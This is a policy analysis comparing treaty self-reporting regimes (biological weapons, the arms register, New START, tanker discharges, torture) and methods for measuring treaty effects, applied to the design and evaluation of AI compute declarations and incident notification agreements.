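Between 60 and 70 per cent of governments are up to date with the periodic reports they have promised under the agreements on biological weapons, the arms trade and torture. These reports are due on a fixed date whether or not anything has happened, so they are a closer precedent for yearly compute declarations than urgent warnings are. Whether the reports change anything depends mostly on who reads them and what those readers can do if a report is false or missing.

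### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 parties, no inspectors and a four-person support unit that handles its paperwork. In 1986 the parties agreed to send each other yearly reports to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The reports now cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Submitting them is a political commitment, and the parties still disagree about whether it is entirely voluntary.

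Participation is rising. The convention's parties sent 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). Another 108 had arrived by 12 September 2025, and the support unit expected a new record. In the United Nations' transcript *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the head of the unit said that the number of parties that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. The unit had run 55 training events since 2022, which may explain part of the fall.

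The quality of the reports is harder to judge. The head of the unit told delegates that they are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and that nobody can use them to assess compliance. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, draws on interviews with 53 experts and describes a lack of analysis and doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. The Soviet Union's reports in the early exchanges did not reveal the large secret weapons programme it was running at the time.

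The parties have also not changed the forms substantially since 1991, and any change needs consensus. In August 2026 Russia was still pressing the others to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group negotiating improvements holds its last scheduled session from 7 to 11 December 2026. A compute agreement could get stuck in the same way, because Article 9 of the model agreement lets any party block a new threshold. A 35-year-old form may still suit vaccine factories, but it would be useless for AI chips. This strengthens the case for asking each country to declare its 50 largest sites instead of using a threshold.

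### The arms trade

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and asked every member state to report to it each year on exports and imports of seven categories of major weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. More than 100 states a year reported in the early 2000s, but far fewer did in the 2010s. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 175 states that have reported at least once, but this total overstates participation because it includes states that reported once in the 1990s and then stopped.

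The register can still record much of the arms trade if many small countries stop reporting, because a few countries sell most of the weapons and UNODA describes their reporting as relatively consistent. Losing a large exporter matters much more. The Trump administration has withdrawn the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, according to *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, a statement by the National Association for Gun Rights, a lobby group that welcomed the decision. A compute register would depend even more on the United States, which has most of the relevant computing power.

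A compute agreement could copy the arms register's use of two sources. Every arms sale has a seller and a buyer, so anyone can compare the two governments' reports. Buyers can still report American weapons now that the United States has left the register. Each country's list of data centres would come only from its own government, but drafters could add a second source by asking countries that export AI chips to declare how many they ship to each party.

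The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, legally requires its parties to report arms transfers every year. The legal requirement seems to have helped only a little. According to Control Arms' *Twelfth Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026), 68 per cent of parties had reported for 2024 by the time researchers analysed the results. The figure is about 60 per cent under the political commitment on biological weapons. The two agreements have different members and forms, so the gap may have little to do with legal force.

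The share of the treaty's annual reports that parties kept private also rose, from 7 per cent for 2015 to 34 per cent for 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025). Some officials may have chosen the private option because the form offered it, rather than to keep information secret. Of the 23 parties that kept their initial reports private, at least 83 per cent had already described their arms transfer controls publicly in a report to another UN programme. Drafters of a compute agreement can prevent such choices by making publication of national totals automatic, as Article 6 of the model agreement does.

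### Nuclear weapons

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026. It was not a narrow treaty because of that cap, but its reporting system is the best example of declarations that the other side could check. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two governments kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons. They exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, such as a missile going out of service. Inspectors visited bases and compared what they found with the database.

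Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications, according to *New START expires*, an Uzbek news report from buzb.uz. Both totals are consistent with other figures. The notifications average 5.7 a day over the 12 years before Russia suspended the exchanges, and the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, gives an average of five to six. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, so the two governments evidently used nearly all of the 324 they were allowed between them in the nine years of inspections before the COVID-19 pandemic.

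The United States and Russia paused New START inspections by agreement in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended both inspections and data exchanges, and said it would not resume them unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks (Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*). The United States then withheld its own data. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's caps, but the State Department could no longer be sure it had done so. In January 2025 the department said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

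In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's caps for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not respond formally before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. That month there were no active negotiations on a replacement (Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026)).

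Governments do not always find reporting easier than limits. Russia stopped reporting under New START three years before the treaty ended, while promising to keep to its limits. It had already reduced its forces to the permitted level, so the limits required little further sacrifice, whereas inspections would have given an adversary access to its bases during a war. A compute agreement could likewise break down in a crisis, when each side most wants to know what the other has. The old declarations would still be useful for a while, because an analyst who knows how many chips a site held last year can better estimate how many it holds now.

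### Oil pollution from tankers

After delivering their cargo, oil tankers traditionally filled some of their empty tanks with sea water to stay stable, then pumped the oily water overboard before loading again. Governments first tried to reduce this pollution by limiting how much oil a tanker could discharge, but they had to rely heavily on captains to record their own discharges. Later rules required owners to install equipment, such as separate tanks for the sea water.

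*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) compared the two kinds of rule and found far higher compliance with the equipment rules. The comparison is unusually good because both kinds applied to the same countries over the same period, and breaking either could save money. Government wealth or public concern for the environment therefore cannot easily explain why owners followed the equipment rules while captains broke the others.

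The equipment rules did better than the discharge limit because violations were much easier to see. A captain could discharge oil at night, far from land, and leave it out of the record book, but an inspector in port could check at any time whether a ship had the right tanks. The rules also moved the decision from captains, who could break the discharge limit on every voyage, to owners, who decided about the tanks once, when ordering the ship. An owner needed a shipyard to build the ship and other companies to certify and insure it, and many of those companies would have refused to help with an illegal ship.

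With separate tanks, crews also had much less oily water to dump. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) credits the success to rules that prevented most violations. The equipment here removed a main source of the pollution, although compliance with an equipment rule does not measure how much oil reaches the sea.

A training run resembles a discharge, while a data centre is more like a tank that inspectors can look at. Other governments should therefore have more confidence in the list of sites under Article 1 of the model agreement than in the reports of training runs under Article 3. Mitchell's findings also support tracking chips from the factory onward.

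### Torture

The Convention against Torture requires each party to report within a year of joining and then every four years. A committee of independent experts questions the government's representatives about the report and publishes recommendations. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) used data on 154 parties from 1988 to 2014 to test whether this process improves conduct.

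Creamer and Simmons measured governments' conduct with a score that covers torture, political killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention. Zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is a standard deviation. Governments that go through reviews may differ from those that don't, so Creamer and Simmons first estimated how likely each state was to have a review in a given year, based on its wealth, institutions, past record and other factors. They then gave more weight to states whose history of reviews was unexpected, to make the reviewed and unreviewed groups more alike. Finally, they compared the groups' scores two years later.

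A single review raised the score by 0.150, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The history of reviews had a larger effect, with one additional review raising the score by about 0.235. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the police and army. The 0.235 estimate is plausible but not secure. It would lose significance at the 5 per cent level if reviewed states scored about 0.1 higher, less than half the estimated effect, for reasons the data do not capture.

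Creamer and Simmons think reviews work mainly by giving people inside the country information and an occasion to use it. The committee typically received more than five alternative accounts from campaign groups and other organisations for each government report. Newspapers in 15 Latin American countries published more about the convention in years when the committee reviewed their governments. Legislators also used the committee's recommendations. The committee told Argentina in 2004 to set up a body to prevent torture, but little happened until 2012. After a UN visit that year, one senator urged colleagues to act quickly because the visitors would come back, and Congress passed a law creating the body before the year ended.

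Even an evasive report can do some good, because it starts a review in which others can correct it. But Creamer and Simmons looked for this mechanism in Latin America because the region's press and campaign groups made it plausible. They expect it to be weaker under stable autocracies, which often submit reports that hide abuses.

The review system has since fallen behind. In August 2025, 26 of the convention's 175 parties were late with their first report and 39 with a later one, according to the Committee against Torture's *Annotated provisional agenda* (2025). Another 45 reports were awaiting review, and the committee had scheduled four for its November session. Italy sent its report in December 2021, but the committee didn't finish reviewing it until spring 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). If the benefit comes from repeated reviews, delays like this probably reduce it.

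### Readers, checks, costs and silence

| Reports | Who uses them | Can others check them? | Cost of preparing them | What happens if none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A few officials | Not under the convention | Often two weeks or more of an official's time | No penalty |
| UN arms register | Governments, researchers and the public | Partly, by comparing sellers with buyers | Depends on how much a country trades | No penalty |
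| New START | The other side's officials and inspectors | Yes, while inspections lasted | High, with several notifications a day | The other side may withhold its own data |
| Oil discharges | Officials who enforce the rules | Rarely | Low | A penalty is possible, but a false record is hard to prove |
| Torture | The committee, campaigners, journalists and legislators | Partly, through alternative accounts | High, with laws, statistics and details of investigations | The committee may hold a review anyway |

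Few officials regularly read the biological weapons reports. At a 2024 workshop, the support unit polled about 60 of the national officials who deal with them. Only 7 per cent regularly read other countries' reports, while 59 per cent rarely or never did. The public can't read most of the reports either, because governments restricted 65 per cent of the 2025 reports to other parties. However, 77 per cent of the officials saw value in discussing the reports together. A compute agreement should therefore require a yearly meeting where experts from each party go through the declarations. The annual review of thresholds in Article 9 of the model agreement could easily include this.

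Public readers could also help, but expert readers in government are probably more important. Some Americans oppose data centres near them and so already have a reason to study figures on the centres' size and power use. But the model agreement keeps site entries confidential, so residents would see only a national total. Creamer and Simmons themselves suspect that arms control depends more on governments' reputations with each other than on public pressure, and the same is probably true of compute declarations between rivals.

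An AI agreement without inspections would not be unusual. Creamer and Simmons cite a count of 224 arms control agreements, of which 86 had no monitoring more intrusive than self-reporting. But the Soviet reports show that such declarations prove little about secret programmes. If governments will not accept inspections, they should at least ask for facts that can be confirmed with satellite images, sales records or another party's declaration. A site's location and power capacity are easier to confirm this way than its purpose.

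Preparing a report can be hard for a small government. In the same poll, a third of the officials said they spent more than two weeks on the biological weapons forms. Some lacked the legal power to demand information from other ministries. Bhutan told the other parties that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Several delegations worried that longer forms would lead to fewer reports.

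Compute declarations should be easier for most countries to prepare. A government with no site above 10,000 H100-equivalents could say so in one line, and the countries with the most sites can generally afford the staff. Data centre operators already know how many chips they have. Collecting their figures could also help governments at home. CBW Events notes that the biological weapons forms bring together ministries that do not normally discuss the subject, and a government collecting compute figures may likewise discover that it had no complete list of its country's data centres.

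*Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), by Creamer and Simmons, found that whether a state reports under the Convention against Torture depends heavily on whether its neighbours do. A compute agreement might therefore gain more from early declarations by a few prominent countries in each region than from general appeals to all countries.

Some governments will still send nothing, but the Committee against Torture can review a country without its report. Cabo Verde and Seychelles had owed their first reports since 1993 when the committee decided to send them specific reminders. The committee eventually reviewed Seychelles' first report in 2018. Cabo Verde did not report, so the committee reviewed the country in 2016 using other information. The parties to a compute agreement could respond to a missing declaration by estimating the total from chip sales and satellite images and publishing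 it. A government that thought the estimate was too high would then have a reason to send the real figure, though one with more chips than the estimate might stay silent.

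## How can one tell whether a treaty caused a change?

To tell whether a treaty caused a change, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, using other countries, earlier years or a statistical model. Two careful studies of the same treaty can disagree widely because they make this estimate in different ways. Compliance figures are of little help, since a government can comply by continuing to do what it was already doing.

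### High compliance with easy promises

By the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists had concluded that governments obey most treaties with little threat of punishment. They thought violations came mainly from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change, and should be addressed with talks and technical help. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion that enforcement hardly mattered. They argued that governments mostly choose to make treaties that require only modest changes.

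They illustrate the mistake with an invented story. To find out whether orchestras need to rehearse, a school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either place, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. A researcher who counts treaty violations without considering the treaty's depth makes the same error.

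Downs and colleagues also use a simple model to argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In the model, two countries tax each other's imports at 100 per cent and could agree to lower their tariffs. The larger the agreed cut, the more each would gain by cheating. A 5 per cent cut will hold if the victim of cheating would retaliate for two periods, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

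Some well-known treaties fit the argument. Under the SALT II agreement of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union could have complied fully while increasing their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Governments made most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty was much more ambitious and had a much worse compliance record. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. That treaty may still have restrained shipbuilding more than a treaty with no violations would have.

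The agreements that cut nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War are exceptions, since they were deep but had no strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede this, but point out that the Soviet collapse makes the counterfactual hard to estimate, because past Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what a very different government would have done.

The argument is also weaker when the parties have little to gain by cheating. Two governments that both want warnings about AI incidents may need an agreement to help them coordinate, but not a threat of punishment.

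### The dispute over IMF commitments

Political scientists have debated selection in detail in the case of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty. A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as buying imports. Each member decides when to accept this obligation and cannot formally withdraw afterwards.

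The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for countries that had not. The treaty may not explain this whole gap of 50 percentage points, because the countries also differed in other ways, such as economic growth and currency reserves. In an article published in 2000, Beth Simmons adjusted for such differences and estimated that the commitment made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. She argued that governments kept the promise because breaking it would damage their credibility with investors.

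Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the IMF usually waited until governments had removed most of their restrictions before urging them to sign. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the last few years before signing. Some leaders may have come to believe in open markets, and would then have lifted restrictions and signed whether or not signing had any effect. Economic statistics do not record such a change of mind, so Simmons could not adjust for it directly.

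To deal with this, von Stein jointly estimated three equations that predict which countries sign, when signatories restrict payments, and when other countries do. The model allows the unmeasured causes of signing to be correlated with the unmeasured causes of restrictions. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that the unmeasured causes that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and to almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, letting investors identify governments already likely to behave well.

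Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government may sign in good faith, face an unexpected crisis, and then try harder to avoid restrictions because it has given its word. They added that the improvement before signing could be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing to join. Von Stein had considered this and doubted it, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signing. A government worried about its reputation would hardly prepare for years and then relax so soon.

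Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. They showed that most of the fall from 27 to 13 points came from other changes to the model, especially the way it handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they reran von Stein's model with the hidden correlation set to zero, the 13-point estimate rose only to about 16. They also argued that one of the variables predicted signing so well that the model could not produce reliable estimates.

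Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, in which a researcher pairs each country that joined a treaty with a similar one that did not, and compares what the two did next. They began with 66 countries that signed and 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not. They used each country's past restrictions, income, trade and other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to sign. The estimated likelihood averaged about 43 per cent for the signatories and 2 per cent for the others, so most of the others were useless for comparison. Between 42 and 47 signatories had a good match, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. In one version of the matched data, 66 per cent of the countries in each group had restrictions in the year before signing. A year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to have them.

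| Comparison | Estimated reduction in restrictions |
|---|---|
| Signatories against all others, with no adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons (2000), adjusted for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein, allowing for unmeasured differences | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, with matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing |

The dispute was not fully settled, because von Stein's estimate of 13 points lies well within the matched estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 43 points. Matching also removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Simmons and Hopkins tried to account for political will by including openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade agreement, but neither may reflect a government's intentions. They also had to drop about a third of the signatories because these had no close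 match. Even so, none of the adjusted estimates is much more than half the raw gap, so simply comparing members of a treaty with non-members is likely to exaggerate its effect.

### Outputs, outcomes and impacts

Researchers also have to decide what kind of change to look for. Outputs are the laws, offices and reports that governments produce to carry out a treaty. Under an AI notification agreement, an output could be a new law that makes developers report incidents within 24 hours. Outcomes are changes in how governments, companies or people behave, such as governments then warning each other sooner. Impacts are changes in the problem that led to the treaty, such as hospitals suffering less damage because they received a warning in time.

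A treaty's effect is usually easiest to establish for outputs, such as new laws, which matter least on their own. A parliament may say that it passed a law to meet a treaty obligation. The damage to hospitals is harder to attribute to a treaty because it depends on many other things, such as how often AI agents attack them and how well the hospitals protect their computers. If AI agents became more capable, the damage could rise even though the treaty helped. It could also fall after a useless treaty because hospitals installed better software.

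Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. An earlier warning may still come too late, as it probably would have in the 2009 influenza pandemic. The IMF dispute is about an outcome, namely whether governments restrict payments. Even if Simmons is right about that, it would take a separate study to show that their economies grew faster as a result.

### A score for effectiveness

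Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed a score for environmental agreements that compares what a treaty achieved with what it could have achieved:

E = (A − N) / (B − N)

Here A is the actual level of performance, N is the level without the treaty, and B is the best attainable level. A treaty scores 0 if it changes nothing, 1 if it achieves everything possible, and below 0 if it makes matters worse.

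Suppose governments used to take weeks to warn each other about AI incidents. Under a new treaty the average delay is 12 days. The best attainable delay is 2 days, the limit in the model notification clauses. If the delay without the treaty would have been 30 days, the score is

(12 − 30) / (2 − 30) = 18/28 ≈ 0.64

But perhaps companies were improving their own monitoring, and the delay would have fallen to 15 days anyway. Then the score is

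(12 − 15) / (2 − 15) = 3/13 ≈ 0.23

The governments behaved the same way in both cases. If the treaty set a deadline of 14 days and every warning took 12, compliance would also be 100 per cent in both.

| Delay without the treaty | Score if the best attainable delay is 2 days | Score if it is 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 20 days | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 15 days | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 12 days | 0 | 0 |
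| 10 days | −0.25 | −0.50 |

All the figures in the table assume an actual delay of 12 days. The sign of the score depends on the no-treaty level, so an error there can make a fairly successful treaty look harmful. An error in the best attainable level changes only the size of the score, as long as that level is below 12 days. An evaluator with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the no-treaty level, and publish a range of scores rather than a single figure.

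The score also doesn't show the size of the improvement, so it should be reported with the number of days saved. If the delay would have been 3 days without the treaty and falls to 2, the treaty scores a perfect 1 for saving one day. In the example with a no-treaty level of 30 days, the treaty scores only 0.64 for saving 18.

### Estimating the no-treaty level

The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without the treaty is to look at what happened before it. Suppose members' average reporting delay was 40 days before they joined and 12 days afterwards. A before-and-after comparison attributes the full 28-day reduction to the treaty, including any improvement that would have happened anyway.

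Comparing members with a control group of non-members can remove some of this error. Suppose the delay among members fell from 40 days to 12, an improvement of 28 days. If the delay among non-members fell from 50 days to 40 over the same period, members would probably have improved by about 10 days without the treaty, so the treaty accounts for the other 18. If non-members instead improved from 50 days to 25, the treaty accounts for only 3. The two groups do not need to start from the same level, but the method assumes that without the treaty they would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether delays in the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

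The IMF case shows why the starting date matters. Countries that later signed Article VIII were already lifting restrictions faster than other countries, so starting the comparison several years before signing would attribute to the treaty changes that may have had other causes. Starting it in the year before signing would leave out anything governments did to prepare. Simmons and Hopkins reduced the problem by choosing pairs of countries with the same record of restrictions before one of them signed, so the gap between them afterwards is roughly the difference in how much they changed.

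Long trends can also mislead. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that two things can appear related only by coincidence or because something else affects both. For example, if governments ratify more human rights treaties while education and incomes rise, prisoners may be treated better because of the education and incomes rather than the treaties. Each year's figures also resemble the previous year's, so thirty years of data on one country provide much less evidence than thirty independent observations would. A researcher who ignores this may mistake chance for a treaty effect.

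Some treaties have no good control group. Almost every country came under the 2005 health regulations at about the same time, so researchers could not compare members with similar non-members. Non-members may also benefit from a treaty. If a member of a notification agreement publishes its warnings, countries outside the agreement can respond sooner too. Comparing members with non-members would then understate the treaty's effect.

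When no single country is a good match, researchers can use synthetic control, which combines several non-members into an artificial comparison country. Suppose one member had an average delay of 40 days before the treaty. Country A's delay was 42 days and country B's was 37, so a mixture of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B gives

0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 37 = 40

A real study would choose the mixture that most closely matched the member's delay over many years. Suppose A's delay later falls to 32 days and B's to 27. The same mixture gives 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 27 = 30 days, the member's estimated delay without the treaty. If its actual delay is 12 days, the estimated effect is again a reduction of 18 days.

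Researchers then repeat the calculation for countries that never joined, as if each had joined. If the method often finds an effect of about 18 days for these countries too, the result for the real member is weak evidence that the treaty caused the change. The method also needs a long record from before the treaty and outsiders that resemble the member. It would be hard to use for the United States, because no mixture of other countries would come close to its computing power.

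*Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2019) applied synthetic control to child mortality and vaccination rates, reportedly the first such analysis of any human rights treaty. The convention is a difficult case because every UN member except the United States has ratified it, which leaves almost no permanent non-members for comparison. Simmons had studied the same convention with a different statistical method and found weak evidence that ratification increased measles vaccination, but no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Governments deliver both vaccines to the same children through much the same clinics, so it is hard to see why a treaty would improve only one rate, and the measles result may be due to chance.

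### A review of 224 studies

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the largest attempt to combine the evidence, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties. They then statistically combined results from 82 of these studies in a meta-analysis, which included 199 estimates and covered 53 treaties.

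Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The reviewers found no measurable overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Poirier and Hoffman note in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that the world trade agreement was associated with less child labour, whereas the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them.

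Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. If they are right, most narrow AI treaties are unlikely to be worth the effort, because they rely on transparency and have no penalties.

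To reduce the risk of reading too much into chance patterns, the reviewers listed comparisons by field, enforcement and study design in advance in their research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But the plan also counted "naming and shaming" as a kind of enforcement, so the finding about sanctions and expulsion may not show what effect public criticism can have, which is the only penalty that most reporting agreements could plausibly use.

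The headline conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties without measurable effects may have had too little rigorous study. Finding no effect is weak evidence that a treaty failed if the data could not have revealed a moderate success. The matched IMF estimate, for example, was compatible with anything from 4 to 43 points. Hoffman and colleagues also write that a single overall effect for all treaties "is not informative". A negotiator would learn very little about trade agreements or weapons bans from an average of the two.

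The scale used for the comparison may also favour trade. The reviewers converted results to Z-statistics, which divide an estimate by its margin of uncertainty. An effect of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 5, while an effect of 10 with an uncertainty of 5 scores only 2. Economists have plentiful yearly data on trade between pairs of countries, so they can measure even small effects precisely. Researchers who study nuclear accidents or secret weapons programmes have much less data. Some of the difference between fields may therefore reflect how much data each has.

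Selection also affects comparisons of treaty designs, because governments do not add sanctions at random. They may add them when they care a great deal about the subject and would have changed their behaviour more anyway, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. But enforcement could look less useful than it is if governments reserve sanctions for treaties they are tempted to break, as the argument of Downs and colleagues implies. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier, reports that enforcement made no difference for trade and finance treaties. Those treaties may already give governments and companies enough reason to comply.

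The reviewers also found larger effects when studies measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation and signing may change governments' attitudes. Another possible explanation is that governments may sign when their behaviour is already at its best, which would make an effect measured at signing look large even if the treaty did nothing. In the IMF data, for example, countries were least likely to restrict payments in the year they signed Article VIII, mainly because the IMF generally did not let them sign while restrictions remained.

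The finding about transparency applies only partly to AI treaties, because most environmental and human rights treaties use reports as a means to something else, such as cleaner air or less torture. A study can find that reporting failed to clean the air even though every government learned more about its neighbours' pollution. The main purpose of a compute reporting or incident notification agreement is better information. The finding is a good reason to doubt that publishing lists of data centres would make governments build fewer of them, but it provides little evidence on whether the lists would improve rivals' estimates of each other's computing power.

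The review found that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to do better, which is more encouraging for a small AI agreement. A small group may be able to agree on stricter terms, but it may also consist of countries that already wanted the same thing. The review excluded treaties between only two countries, so it provides no direct evidence about one between the United States and China.

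## What should be measured to judge an AI reporting or notification agreement?

These agreements are meant mainly to inform governments, so evaluators should measure whether each party learns more about the others, or learns it sooner, than it would have without the agreement. They can do much of this within a few years. Judging an agreement by the number of AI disasters would take far longer because serious incidents are rare.

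### Measures for compute reporting

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parties that report on time | Whether governments send their declarations | Whether the declarations are true |
| Coverage: declared capacity divided by an independent estimate | Large omissions | Small omissions, or which site is missing |
| Errors found per random check | How accurate the entries for declared sites are | Anything about undeclared sites |
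| Error in each government's estimate of the others' capacity | Whether the declarations taught anyone anything | Whether the knowledge made a difference |
| Decisions that used the declarations | Whether officials found the information useful | Whether the decisions were good |

The share of parties reporting on time is easy to calculate but can mislead. If 19 of 20 parties send their lists on time and the United States does not, the share is 95 per cent, but by the UN panel's figures, their lists would cover at most about 25 per cent of the computing power. Evaluators should publish both percentages.

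Error counts should similarly be adjusted for the number of visits. If inspectors find 2 errors in 10 random visits one year and 3 in 30 the next, the error rate has halved even though the count has risen. Visits to sites already under suspicion should be counted separately, since they will turn up more errors.

Trade records offer a further check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with chip smuggling, though mismatched records alone cannot prove it.

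### Coverage, with invented numbers

Suppose a government declares data centres with a total capacity of 8 gigawatts, and independent analysts estimate 10, give or take 1.5. Coverage is 8/10, or 0.80. But the true capacity could be anywhere from 8.5 to 11.5 gigawatts, so coverage could be as low as

8/11.5 ≈ 0.70

or as high as

8/8.5 ≈ 0.94

The whole range is below 1, so something is probably missing, but the amount could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 gigawatts. If the government had declared 9 gigawatts, the range would have been 0.78 to 1.06, and the analysts could not have told whether anything was missing.

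With the same estimate, a government that has 10 gigawatts can leave up to 1.5 gigawatts out of its report without this measure catching it. That is more than the capacity of the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle with about 1.04 gigawatts in November 2026.

Coverage below 1 can also have an innocent explanation. The declaration may leave out sites under the reporting threshold, or the two figures may measure power differently. "IT power" is the capacity needed for the computers alone. To include cooling and other equipment, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. If the declared 8 gigawatts is IT power and the estimated 10 includes the other equipment, the comparable declared figure is between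 9.6 and 11.2 gigawatts, which explains most or all of the gap.

### How good are the outside estimates?

The most useful public data for this purpose are in two Epoch AI databases. The first lists data centres, which researchers find and measure using satellite images, permits and company statements. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It therefore cannot supply a national total, but it can help check individual sites. Epoch AI's estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

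A total has to come from the second database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which estimates sales from company revenue, prices and disclosures. Most of its 90 per cent intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. For an estimate of 10 gigawatts, that interval would run from 6.7 to 15, so a declaration of 8 would give coverage between 0.53 and 1.2. Such public data could not confirm even the omission in the example above.

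Totals may be more reliable than the separate figures, because some errors cancel out. Nvidia disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips and 4 million older Hopper chips, excluding China. The model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales had estimated 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15 per cent too few, and 4.3 million Hopper chips, which was too many. Its combined total was off by only about 2 per cent.

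China is a much harder case because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, on top of apparently about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production. China's total would be between 1.5 and 2.8 million. If China had declared 1.5 million, coverage could have been anywhere from 0.54 to 1, so an evaluator could not have told whether the declaration was complete or left out nearly half.

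*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives two similar estimates of China's compute. One analyst counted chips and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second analyst published a day after the first and admits to a lot of guesswork. The first figure also includes Western cloud capacity, which a list of chips on Chinese territory would omit.

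Analysts can also create a false gap by mixing number formats. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that at a 2025 conference, China gave its national AI capacity as 788 exaFLOPS (788 × 10^18 operations per second) in 16-bit numbers. Dividing by an H100's 16-bit speed gives about 800,000 H100-equivalents, but mistakenly using its 8-bit speed would give only 400,000.

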